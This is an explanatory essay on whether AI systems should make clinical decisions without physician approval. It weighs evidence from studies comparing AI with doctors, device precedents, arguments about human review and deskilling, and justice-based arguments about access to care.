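# Fully autonomous medical decisions by AI: justice, patient autonomy and empathy

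## What it means for a machine to decide in medicine

A fully autonomous clinical decision is a decision about a patient's care that a machine makes and carries out without a human authorising that individual case. Medicine already relies on a few machines that do this, mostly small, single-purpose devices such as implanted defibrillators. Artificial intelligence (AI), particularly the large language models behind today's chatbots, could extend such decisions to history-taking, diagnosis, prescribing and much of the rest of ordinary medicine. Doctors, bioethicists, technologists and lawmakers disagree about whether to let these systems act without a doctor's approval.

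Professional bodies have mostly wanted AI to assist doctors. The American Medical Association (AMA) prefers the phrase "augmented intelligence", and the American College of Physicians would limit AI to "a supportive role". *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, rejects both positions. The essay, co-written by the former White House health adviser Zeke Emanuel, predicts that AI alone will do the thinking parts of medicine better than doctors working with or without it. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, disagrees in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026): "As it is today, physicians have to be in the loop." A human in the loop is a person who must approve each machine decision before it takes effect. In Utah, a pilot already lets an AI system renew prescriptions.

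### The steps of a clinical decision

A single clinical decision involves several jobs. Suppose an older man comes to a clinic with palpitations. Someone has to gather information by asking about his symptoms and recording his heart's rhythm. Someone then has to make a diagnosis, in this case atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots that lead to a stroke. A blood thinner would lower his risk of stroke but raise his risk of bleeding, so someone has to rank the options by what matters to him. He may fear a stroke most, or he may worry more about bleeding because he works with sharp tools and lives two hours from a hospital. Then someone with the authority to do so approves the prescription, a pharmacist dispenses the drug, and someone follows up to check for bleeding.

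According to the JAMA essay, generative AI already rivals or outperforms licensed physicians at five tasks: eliciting relevant information, listing the possible diagnoses, specifying tests, prescribing treatment in line with guidelines, and managing chronic disease. These tasks cover gathering, diagnosing and following up, but they cover ranking only in part, because a guideline ranks treatments for a typical patient, and the man with the sharp tools may not be typical. The AMA emphasizes this step. In a framework that Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) reported, the association and the Digital Medicine Society make physicians responsible for decisions that reflect each patient's "unique circumstances, preferences, and goals". A machine can ask a patient about his goals and use the answers, but success at the five tasks is not yet evidence that it does this well.

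A machine can also take on only one step of a medical decision. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease in primary-care clinics, but it does not treat patients. According to *Developing medical devices with emerging technologies*, a 2026 review, it was the first system authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to diagnose without a physician's interpretation. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) describes newer software, in which networks of AI programs divide a goal into tasks, carry them out with outside tools, and might order a test or change a dose by themselves.

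Authorising a treatment differs from the other steps. Software can release an order as easily as draft one, but authorising means using authority that someone has granted, and usually answering for the result. Ranisch and Salloch explain that engineers use "autonomous" in a more modest sense, for a system that works with little or no human intervention after deployment. Philosophers disagree about whether real agency also requires mental states. Much of the dispute over delegation can proceed without settling that question, because a patient who receives the wrong drug is harmed whether or not the machine had intentions.

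### Where case-by-case authorisation ends

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a viewpoint in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR), sorts medical AI into five levels, A0 to A4. The level depends mainly on who has the authority to carry out the action and whether a human authorises the particular case. Familiar kinds of system, and one imaginary system at the top level, fit the scale roughly as follows.

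| Level | Name | Example | Who authorises the individual case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Software summarises a patient's record before an appointment | The clinician, who makes every decision |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Software marks a possible growth during a colonoscopy | The clinician, who decides whether to remove it |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Software prepares a drug order and holds it | The clinician, whose approval releases the order |
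| A3 | Bounded delegated action | An insulin pump adjusts its wearer's dose within set limits | Nobody |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | An AI agent runs a patient's cancer treatment for months and revises the plan as the disease changes | Nobody |

Each level applies to a task and an action in a particular workflow, so one product can operate at several levels. A hospital might limit a program to A2 for new prescriptions but allow A3 for repeat prescriptions of a blood-pressure pill. In Liu and Liu's view, A1 or A2 may remain the right level for many tasks, and not every system ought to move higher.

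Case-by-case authorisation ends between A2 and A3, a point Liu and Liu call the delegation boundary. Other writers draw the line in much the same place. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, separates drafting orders for a clinician to approve from placing them autonomously. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* places the critical transition where advice becomes delegated execution. This agreement is encouraging, but these are conceptual proposals, and Liu and Liu want independent tests of whether different people would classify the same system in the same way.

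Such tests would matter because a doctor can be present without authorising anything. In November 2026 Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a draft law that defines meaningful review: before an output reaches a patient, a licensed clinician must have judged that particular output for that particular person, and must have been free to alter or refuse it. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) lists five practices that would fail this definition:

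- spot checks on some outputs and not others;
- review that comes only once the patient already has the result;
- confirmation merely that the software worked, or that someone filled in all the paperwork;
- a default under which the output takes effect if the clinician does nothing;
- review by a clinician who is too overloaded, too rushed or too poorly informed to judge each case.

In the fourth practice, which engineers call a human on the loop, a supervisor watches and can intervene. By the Utah drafters' standard, this counts as delegation. The fifth is harder to classify, because a hospital can run a system that is A2 on paper while its tired staff approve everything. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026) describes diagnostic AI systems in sub-Saharan Africa whose outputs staff may act on without mandatory review, usually because of workflow or infrastructure pressures. Review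 can therefore disappear "by design or by default", and a clinic may cross the boundary into delegation without anyone having chosen to.

Humans still decide something when a machine acts autonomously. The Utah draft, for example, includes a class of systems that act before a provider's review but under an approved written protocol. Whoever approves the protocol authorises action in a kind of case in advance, and the machine then applies the rule to each patient.

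### Machines that already act alone

An automated external defibrillator (AED) is the box on the wall of an airport or school that a bystander can use on someone in cardiac arrest. Sticky pads pick up the heart's electrical rhythm, and software assesses whether a shock could correct it. According to the FDA's *Automated External Defibrillators (AEDs)*, a semi-automated model then prompts the user to press a button, while a fully automated model delivers the shock without user intervention. The button is the difference between A2 and A3, but that difference is small because a bystander who cannot read a heart rhythm cannot judge whether the software is right.

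The software is accurate but not perfect. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system* (Didon, Jekova and colleagues, 2024) examined 285 cardiac arrests that the Paris Fire Brigade treated with one new model, and compared the device's decisions with the judgement of three emergency physicians who read the recordings afterwards. The device recognised ventricular fibrillation, the chaotic rhythm that most needs a shock, in 657 of 692 analyses (94.9%). It wrongly advised a shock in 10 of 1,720 analyses of rhythms that did not call for one. Some of the authors work for the manufacturer. The study also included only patients for whom the device advised a shock at its first analysis, so it cannot measure how often the device misses a shockable rhythm at the start. Errors are rare but can be grave: *A fatal combination of situs inversus, pregnancy and cardiac arrest* (Calle, De Leeuw and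 colleagues, 2016) describes a patient who received wrongful shocks, probably because the device mistook a fast, faint heartbeat for fibrillation.

People accept these errors largely because waiting is worse. In the Sudden Cardiac Arrest Foundation's *FDA encourages the public to learn to use AEDs*, an FDA medical officer says the chance of survival falls by 7% to 10% for every minute the heart stays in the abnormal rhythm, which leaves no time to telephone a cardiologist. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, a 2026 framework for dividing work between doctors and AI, lists time-critical consequences among the signs that physicians should not delegate a task. But for a defibrillator, the shortage of time is the main reason to delegate. Perhaps urgency favours delegation when the machine is reliable and no expert is at hand, but counts against it when a doctor is in the room and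 nobody could catch the machine's error afterwards.

The implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) automatically detects and treats dangerous heart rhythms from inside the body, for years, often while the patient is asleep. Modi (2026), in *Beyond Terminator Narratives*, offers it as a model for clinical AI. In his account, doctors accepted the ICD before its detection was perfect because they could program the zones in which it acts, set its therapies in tiers, override it and inspect its record later, and because manufacturers, clinicians and health systems each knew their responsibilities. Modi is a cardiologist reasoning from his own field, and he gives no survey or history of how the ICD came to be accepted, but the features he names are real, and a language model in a clinic may lack them.

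Insulin pumps are the third precedent. *FDA Approves First Artificial Pancreas Faster Than Anyone Expected* (Hurley, 2016) describes Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which the FDA approved in September 2016. The device connects a continuous glucose monitor to a pump and uses an algorithm to deliver insulin automatically. Too much insulin can kill, yet the device sets doses day and night without a doctor watching.

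All three devices may carry out an error before anyone can interrupt it, a danger that Agler (2026), an FDA official, lists among the risks of autonomy in the talk *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*. In *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, Liu and Liu (2026) argue that a machine that acts on the body must be competent, but that its authority should also depend on whether people can detect a failure, interrupt it, reverse it or compensate for it clinically, and limit its consequences. The insulin pump does fairly well on this test, since the monitor shows a falling glucose level and the wearer can stop the pump and eat sugar. The defibrillator does worse because nobody can reverse a shock, so the case for letting it act is that the patient would almost certainly die without one.

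Each device makes a narrow decision toward a goal that hardly anyone disputes at that moment, such as keeping the heart beating or glucose at a safe level. Patients with an ICD or a pump also agreed to it beforehand and can ask a doctor to switch it off. These precedents therefore refute the view that a machine must never make a life-critical decision alone, but they give much less support to delegating a choice on which reasonable patients differ, such as whether to have another round of chemotherapy.

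### Four principles, two kinds of justice, two kinds of autonomy

Medical ethicists commonly use four principles: beneficence (the duty to do patients good), nonmaleficence (the duty not to harm them), autonomy (respect for a patient's own decisions) and justice (fairness among patients). *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) shows how these principles can conflict when an AI agent decides. In its hypothetical case, a 67-year-old with metastatic pancreatic cancer wants aggressive treatment whatever the prognosis, after two lines of treatment have failed. If the agent recommends palliative care, it puts avoiding risk above the patient's wish. If it gives a third line of chemotherapy and the patient dies of the side effects, it has respected autonomy but failed in beneficence and nonmaleficence. A human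 oncologist would face the same conflict, so the case alone does not count against machines. It shows that a machine making such decisions needs a method for weighing the principles, and that someone has to choose that method.

Justice has two parts. Distributive justice is fairness in who receives care, benefits and burdens. Procedural justice is fairness in how decisions are made, which includes giving reasons, being consistent and allowing appeal. If a hospital short of ventilators used a secret formula to allocate them, families could still complain that the process was unfair, even if the allocation was defensible.

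"Autonomy" is the more confusing word, because engineers apply it to machines and it also has two meanings in medicine. Patient autonomy is a patient's authority to decide about their own care by their own values. Ranisch and Salloch recount how it displaced medical paternalism over the second half of the twentieth century. Professional autonomy is a clinician's freedom to decide by their own judgement, which *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (Funer and Wiesing, 2024) treats as an ethical problem in its own right. The two can support each other. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, a 2026 paper, calls for clinicians to have full professional autonomy over algorithmic outputs so that they can help patients reach decisions that fit their values. But a doctor who is free to overrule a machine is also free to overrule a patient's preference that the machine has recorded, so defending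 the doctor's freedom protects the patient only if doctors use it on the patient's behalf.

Another question is who may delegate a medical decision to a machine. *AI4People*, a 2018 ethical framework, describes autonomy as a balance between the decision-making power people keep and the power they willingly hand to machines. On that view, patients exercise autonomy when they choose to let a machine decide, but may not if their hospital makes that choice for them.

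### The two arguments

The case for delegation combines a claim about quality with three claims about justice.

1. AI alone decides at least as well as a doctor, or as a doctor with AI.
2. AI can reach everyone cheaply, including people who now see no doctor.
3. AI treats like patients alike.
4. Explicit rules, which a machine can apply, share scarce goods more fairly than case-by-case human judgement.

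Therefore health systems should let AI make clinical decisions without a doctor approving each one.

Each premise can be accepted or rejected separately. Someone who doubts premise 1 for a well-staffed hospital might still accept delegation in a district without doctors because of premise 2. Whichever premises someone accepts, the argument also depends on the unstated assumption that better and fairer results are enough to justify removing human approval.

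Opponents deny that assumption, and offer three things that a medical decision needs besides a good result.

5. Good medical decisions depend on the patient's own values.
6. They require human empathy.
7. They require a person who answers for them.

Therefore delegating such decisions to a machine wrongs patients, even where results improve.

This argument also has a gap. It works only if a doctor's approval can meet the requirements in premises 5 to 7 and a machine cannot, but a doctor who signs forty machine-written orders in an hour may meet none of them. Premise 5 also doesn't specify who must apply the values, and Bisson and colleagues propose giving AI agents a structured, regularly updated profile of each patient's preferences. For premise 6, *Adopting and expanding ethical principles for generative artificial intelligence* (2023) relies on human involvement in treatment to keep care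 empathetic, which assumes that the humans involved have the time and inclination to show empathy.

Premise 7 can mean different things. *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* (2023) points out that the law could secure legal responsibility with no human in the loop by holding a system's owner strictly liable (liable without proof of fault). Those who object that a machine's decision over life and death offends human dignity also want a human as the final link in the chain. The paper is mainly about weapons, but it extends this idea to end-of-life decisions and the distribution of medical resources.

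Premises 1 and 5 are also related. If a good decision fits the patient's values, then a test of diagnostic accuracy, however large, measures only part of what "at least as well" must mean.

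## Whether AI decides better alone, or together with a doctor

The case for delegating medical decisions to AI starts from the premise that AI alone decides at least as well as a doctor alone, or as a doctor using AI. These two comparisons need separate evidence. If AI outperforms only doctors who work without it, hospitals could give every doctor an AI adviser instead. Decision quality is a reason to stop requiring a doctor's approval only if that approval adds nothing or makes decisions worse.

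### The argument in JAMA

In the JAMA essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla expect AI alone to outperform both physicians and physicians aided by AI. They reviewed the articles on AI in medicine published since January 2024 and claim on that basis that generative AI already matches or beats physicians at five basic tasks, from eliciting information to managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it may lose skill. They also write that keeping a doctor to catch the AI's mistakes "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance".

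As Axios quotes their forecast, they expect only that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". The forecast covers just the thinking parts of medicine, and they accept that surgery, childbirth and colonoscopy still need human hands. A follow-up by Emanuel and Baker-Butler in STAT has a similarly limited title: *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030* (2026).

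According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), two of the authors have money at stake. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai and OpenAI. This is a reason to check how well the cited studies support the argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. The authors list several weaknesses. Most of their evidence comes from simulated exams. A few recent studies found that physicians matched or beat AI, including at diagnosing intermittent atrial fibrillation and at cases with atypical features. Models also still behave unpredictably in adversarial tests, in which researchers try to make them fail.

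A bolder claim followed within weeks, when the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said at the end of September 2026 that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash* (Landi, 2026) reports the remark and an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that AI can already perform 16% to 22% of US outpatient care.

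### AI against doctors working alone

The studies behind these claims differ greatly in how closely they resemble real care. The table runs from the most artificial setting to the treatment of actual patients. Its emergency-room results come from *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, Science, 2026).

| AI system | What it worked on | Result | Source |
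|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator | 56 difficult written cases, with an $8,000 budget | Correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, at 19.1% lower cost per case | Medical Economics |
| OpenAI's o3 | 377 complex cases from real practice, in writing | Correct diagnosis in first place in 60% of cases; 20 internists managed 15.9% on 302 of them | Medical Economics |
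| Google's AMIE | 159 simulated consultations | Favourable ratings for drawing out complaints: 97%, against 50% for physicians | Medical Economics |
| OpenAI's o1 | Records of 76 real emergency patients, as a second opinion | Exact or very close diagnosis at triage in 67.1% of cases; two physicians managed 55.3% and 50.0% | Brodeur and colleagues |
| A voice assistant for insulin | Real patients with type 2 diabetes | Median of 15 days to the optimal dose, against more than 56 days when physicians adjusted it | Medical Economics |

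The Microsoft comparison is the least fair to doctors, because they had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. A doctor facing a rare disease would normally use all of these. The AI's fourfold advantage is therefore over doctors working from memory on unusually hard cases, which is unlike their usual work.

Brodeur and colleagues ran a fairer comparison. They randomly selected patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and took the text in each record at three points: arrival, the first examination by a physician, and admission to a ward or intensive care. At each point, two AI models (o1 and an older one) and two experienced physicians listed the likely diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them. The blinding worked. When asked to guess whether a list came from a human or a machine, one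 grader answered "can't tell" 83.6% of the time and the other 94.4%.

The AI was more accurate than the physicians at every stage, but its lead shrank as more information came in. At the first examination, it found the exact or a very close diagnosis in 72.4% of cases, compared with 61.8% and 52.6% for the physicians. By admission, the figures were 81.6% compared with 78.9% and 69.7%, and the differences were no longer statistically significant. The AI's lead was therefore largest early on, when an emergency department most needs help.

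But besides making a diagnosis, emergency doctors must decide who can wait, who needs a bed and what to do in the next ten minutes, as Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, objected to the use of emergency room "decisions" in a press release, because the task was to give a second opinion. The model was also given only text, while a doctor in the room can see that a patient is grey and sweating.

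The team's other experiments, on written cases, gave mixed results. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, o1-preview, an early version of the model, earned a median of 89% of the available points, while physicians using conventional resources in an earlier study had earned 34%. But on 18 teaching cases, the model was not significantly better than doctors at listing the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous conditions a doctor must rule out first. The team titled an earlier version of the paper *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), but dropped "superhuman" before publication in Science.

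These figures may understate what AI can do now, because o1 dates from 2024 and developers have released much stronger models since. They may also overstate it, because clinicians had tidied up most of the written cases beforehand. Newer research has moved from diagnosis towards whole plans of care. *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* (Topol, 2026) describes two systems of this kind, MIRA from Jacob Kather's group in Germany and one from Google, which both appeared in Nature in June 2026.

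In the table, only the insulin trial let an AI system adjust the treatment of real patients. It was randomised and showed a large effect, so it is the table's best evidence for delegation. But adjusting insulin towards a target is a narrow task with a measurable goal, much like what insulin pumps already do without a doctor. Randomised trials also support the use of AI to read medical images, which Topol (2026), in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, considers AI's most significant contribution to medicine so far. We can't infer from trials in these two areas how well AI would manage a confused 80-year-old with five diseases.

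### Getting the facts from a patient

Robert Wachter, a physician whose book on AI in medicine the JAMA essay criticises, agrees in his first reply, *On Straw Men and Doormen*, that AI will often outperform humans "given a curated set of facts". But he doubts that patients can supply such facts, because they usually don't know which parts of their story matter. He cites a 2026 Oxford study by Bean and colleagues, in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described the case than when it received a written vignette.

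Wachter (2026) published Emanuel and Baker-Butler's reply on his blog, in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*. They say that the Oxford participants were describing somebody else's illness. A participant might read that a patient had the worst headache of their life and tell the chatbot about a "bad headache", a mistake the sufferer would not make. They contrast the Oxford study with the AMIE study, in which physicians rated Google's system better than doctors at asking about complaints, other symptoms, past illness, family history and medication.

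The criticism of the Oxford study is reasonable, but weaker than its critics suggest. AMIE's patients were actors, so they too were describing illnesses they did not have. Real patients can also play down a symptom, or leave out one they find embarrassing. The two studies may not conflict, since AMIE asks its own follow-up questions, while a chatbot at home may depend on what the user thinks to type. In that case, the Oxford result is a warning about people consulting a general chatbot by themselves, and is weaker evidence against a clinic's system that takes a proper history.

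Their other counterexample is harder to dismiss because it involved real patients. Zeltzer and colleagues studied 461 visits in which an AI system first interviewed the patient in a structured online chat and recommended treatment. A physician with access to the AI's recommendation then saw the patient and made the final recommendation. Judges rated the AI's recommendations higher than the physicians'.

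Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out three limits of the study. The visits were to a virtual urgent-care service and mostly concerned simple respiratory and urinary complaints. In 21% of cases, the AI was not confident enough to make a recommendation. The physicians who judged the recommendations knew which came from the AI, so their attitudes to AI could have raised or lowered the scores. The study therefore shows that AI can gather enough information from real patients to treat a sore throat or a bladder infection well, but it provides little evidence about harder cases, where Wachter's worry is most serious.

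### When a doctor's override helps

The physicians in Zeltzer's study could see the AI's advice and still did worse than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on humans working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. According to Medical Economics, they found that pairing the two helped when humans were better than the AI to begin with, but produced worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone.

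For example, Brodeur and colleagues used baseline figures from six diagnostic cases, on which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, had a median score of 92% by itself. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, only slightly more than the 74% scored by physicians without it.

A doctor's review of a machine's decisions can do harm, because the doctor may change right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions and a careful doctor reviews them all, correcting half of the errors and wrongly overriding only 2% of the right answers. Whether the review reduces the total number of errors depends on how accurate the machine is.

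| Machine's right answers | Errors the doctor corrects | Right answers the doctor spoils | Right answers after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 (80%) | 1,000 | 160 | 8,840 |
| 9,000 (90%) | 500 | 180 | 9,320 |
| 9,800 (98%) | 100 | 196 | 9,704 |

The doctor behaves the same way in every row. The doctor's review adds 840 correct decisions with the weakest AI but removes 96 with the best, because the best AI leaves few errors to correct and nearly every override replaces a correct answer.

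In general, let *a* be the machine's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that the doctor spoils. Review changes overall accuracy by

*c*(1 − *a*) − *s* × *a*

and so it helps only when *c*/*s* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). With a machine that is right 90% of the time, the doctor must be more than 9 times as likely to change a wrong answer into a right one as to spoil a right answer. At 98%, the doctor must be more than 49 times as likely. The doctor in the table manages 25 times, and therefore stops being useful once the machine is right about 96% of the time.

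This supports Emanuel and his co-authors in one respect, because reviewers will find it harder to help as machines improve. But the formula does not include the doctor's own accuracy. A doctor who is less accurate than the machine can still improve its results by stepping in rarely and for good reason, for instance when the record belongs to a different patient. The finding that hybrids lose to a superior machine therefore reflects how people have behaved in experiments, and better training or design could change it.

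The formula also counts every error as equally bad, although some medical errors do far more harm than others. In the bottom row, the doctor removes 100 errors but introduces 196. If the removed errors were on average twice as harmful as the new ones, the review would still do slightly more good than harm. This might happen if the removed errors were missed heart attacks and the new ones were unnecessary blood tests. To decide whether to keep a reviewer, a hospital would therefore need to know which errors the reviewer catches, as well as the average accuracy.

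The essay uses chess as a precedent. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and by 2017 computers alone had surpassed even the best teams of humans and computers. Medicine could develop the same way. But a chess program has complete information about the board and a clear definition of winning, whereas a doctor may know something about a patient that the machine was never given.

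### How doctors treat a machine's advice

Two tendencies affect how a reviewer scores on this test. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong, so it lowers the share of errors that a doctor corrects. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to distrust a machine's advice even after hearing that it is more accurate, which leads doctors to change a larger share of right answers to wrong ones.

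*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes two experiments on automation bias. In one, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that taught them to evaluate its answers. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult an AI. Half received only accurate advice, while the other half received advice with planted errors in three of the cases. One of those three cases described a woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the nerve-muscle connection. The AI suggested ALS, a fatal disease, and cited an electrical muscle test that was not in the information given to the physicians. Physicians who received the flawed advice averaged 73.3% on a score of diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received accurate advice.

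Because every participant took the course, the trial can't show how much the training helped, only that it did not make them immune. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect in 457 US clinicians who assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. When the clinicians saw predictions from a systematically biased AI, their accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower than when they worked unaided. Showing them which areas of the chest X-ray the AI had used, a common proposal for helping doctors spot bad advice, recovered little of the loss.

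Both sides can use these results. If trained doctors follow bad advice, requiring a doctor's approval protects patients less than they may suppose. But a machine acting alone would have carried out every planted error, while some physicians presumably resisted them. The experiments also used advice far worse than anyone would want from an autonomous system, with errors in half the cases in Qazi's flawed group. Even a mediocre reviewer helps when a machine is that unreliable. To find out whether review helps with a very accurate machine, researchers would need to plant errors rarely and also count how often doctors reject correct advice.

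Algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust machines too little, has had less attention in this debate, although it matters more as machines improve. Roughly 75% of studies on the subject find it, according to Medical Economics, and it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. A doctor who can't tell good advice from bad may trust machines both too much and too little, accepting a plausible error in one case and rejecting correct but surprising advice in another.

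One popular remedy is to have doctors record their own judgement before they see the AI's. W. Michael Brode recommends this in a 2026 review in JAMA Internal Medicine. The evidence Bihorac collects is disappointing so far. In a trial with 70 US physicians, average reasoning scores were 82% when the physician went first and 85% when the AI did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another experiment, 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while the AI's advice grew steadily less reliable, and recording their own view first did not improve their overall accuracy.

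The trial with 70 physicians also found that the AI was biased toward the physician's diagnoses. In an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges, an AI that had seen the physician's three diagnoses repeated all three in 48% of cases. When the AI answered first, the two lists matched completely in only 3%. A doctor may therefore learn very little from the AI's agreement if it has already seen her diagnoses.

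A more promising arrangement is to have doctors review only the cases where the machine is likely to be wrong. Suppose the machine that was right 98% of the time marked 1,000 of its 10,000 answers as doubtful, including 150 of its 200 errors. The same doctor, reviewing only those, would correct 75 errors and change 17 right answers to wrong ones. The total number of right answers would rise to 9,858, which is better than the machine alone and much better than having the doctor review everything. This works only if the machine can reliably identify its doubtful answers. The system in Zeltzer's study was at least designed to do so, and made no recommendation in a fifth of cases. The other 9,000 patients would receive fully autonomous decisions, so this compromise grants much of what the JAMA paper argues for.

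### Deskilling

Deskilling is the loss of ability that can follow when people hand a task to a machine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) reported it among endoscopists, the doctors who look for growths in the bowel, after they had worked with AI-assisted colonoscopy. Emanuel and his co-authors treat deskilling as another reason to expect AI to decide better alone, since doctors' skills will be declining.

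Deskilling weakens the case for having doctors review AI decisions. A doctor who catches half of a machine's errors in the first year may catch fewer after five years of mostly agreeing with it, so a short trial could overstate the long-term benefit of review. But full delegation would probably erode skill faster, because doctors would no longer practise the task. A hospital that had delegated diagnosis for a decade might have nobody competent to notice that the system was failing or to replace it. Anyone who cites deskilling in favour of autonomous AI therefore also has to explain who will check the system and who will take over if it fails.

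The loss may depend on how people use the tool. Bihorac reports a Chinese experiment in which some fourth-year medical students could ask an AI for answers, while others had an AI that only asked them to explain their reasoning. A week after the researchers withdrew both tools, the students faced one difficult case. Of those who had started with reasoning prompts alone, 24.6% reached the right diagnosis, compared with 14.4% of those who could get answers from the start and 9% of those who had worked without AI. The evidence is limited, because the test used only one case and the analysis covered only 389 of the 496 students who entered the trial. Still, the result counts against the view that any help from AI makes doctors worse.

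### Better decisions and better care

Even an AI that did best in every comparison above might not make patients healthier. The physician Sumant Ranji argues this in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, drawing on the history of quality improvement, the effort to make hospitals better by measuring what they do. Hospitals have often adopted measures of process, such as whether doctors follow a guideline, that turned out to have little connection with outcomes, such as whether the patient recovers. Most studies comparing AI with physicians also measure processes. Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary-care clinics, where software built on a language model improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect the rate of treatment failure.

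The Kenyan trial tested AI as an aid to clinicians, so defenders of autonomous AI could argue that the clinicians failed to use good advice. They may be right, but we can't tell from this trial, which is a fair reason to want trials in which AI alone treats real patients and researchers count recoveries, complications and deaths. Such trials are difficult to run because current regulations and rules on liability and payment limit how far anyone can test AI alone in a working clinic.

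Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply to Wachter that caution also harms patients. They cite estimates that doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year and prescribe drugs considered unsuitable for the elderly to 15% to 35% of older people living outside institutions. They compare a doctor in the loop to a human driver in a car with automatic safety features, which in their account would kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars. The figures on medical error show how much room there is for improvement and belong in any fair comparison, but they don't show that autonomous AI would make fewer errors in ordinary care. For most of the five tasks, autonomous medical AI has almost nothing comparable to the long record of driverless cars on public roads.

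Wachter's other objection compares doctors to a hotel doorman. The hotel replaces him with an automatic door and only afterwards notices that he also greeted guests and kept an eye on the street. Doctors may also do valuable work that people would notice only after replacing them. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a doorman doesn't cause deaths, while keeping a doctor in the loop might. That is a good answer if the overlooked work consists of pleasant extras, but it is weaker if doctors also notice that a patient can't afford the drug or is afraid to go home. Vinay Prasad, an oncologist who finds the essay's claim plausible, suggests that much of the human side of cancer care doesn't need an oncologist, and that a local nurse with a good bedside manner could work alongside the AI.

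John Whyte of the AMA disputes the comparison, telling Axios that performing a diagnostic test alone is not practising medicine. That may not satisfy a patient whose cancer was missed, but Whyte is right that the five tasks leave out part of a doctor's job. Adam Rodman, a senior author of the emergency-room study, partly agrees with him despite the study's results. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports an article in which Rodman and his colleague Parsons accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. They still want a human to be responsible for treatment, because someone has to weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk and answer for the outcome.

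## Justice through access to care

Studies of accuracy usually compare AI with a doctor who has time for the case, but many patients have no such doctor. They may wait months for an appointment, live hours from the nearest clinic or go without care altogether. An AI that is somewhat worse than a doctor could still serve them much better than the care they get now. This access argument for letting AI decide without a doctor's approval appeals to distributive justice, because the people who now receive the least care would gain the most. *What Do We Do with Physicians When Autonomous AI-Enabled Workflow is Better* (2024), an article in the American Journal of Bioethics, also starts from the shortage of providers at every level and the rising cost of human clinical labour.

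### A machine or nothing

In an invented example, 1,000 people in a rural district have a treatable disease. The local doctors recognise it in 90% of the patients they see, but they reach only 40% of the people who have it, so they find 360 cases. An AI system recognises it in only 80% of the patients it assesses, but it reaches 85% of the people who have it by phone, so it finds 680 cases, almost twice as many despite being less accurate.

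The share of cases found is reach multiplied by accuracy. With a reach of 85%, the machine could miss more than half of the cases it saw and still find more in total than the doctors, as long as its accuracy exceeded about 42%. This calls for caution, because a patient whom the machine wrongly reassures may stop looking for help, and the calculation ignores healthy people who receive needless treatment.

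The comparison between AI care and no care applies only to the 600 people whom the doctors do not reach. The outcome for the other 400 depends on whether the AI works alongside the doctors or replaces them.

| Arrangement | Cases found among the 400 who had a doctor | Cases found among the 600 who had none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors only | 360 | 0 | 360 |
| Machine replaces the doctors | 320 | 360 | 680 |
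| Doctors stay, and the machine serves everyone else it can reach | 360 | 360 | 720 |

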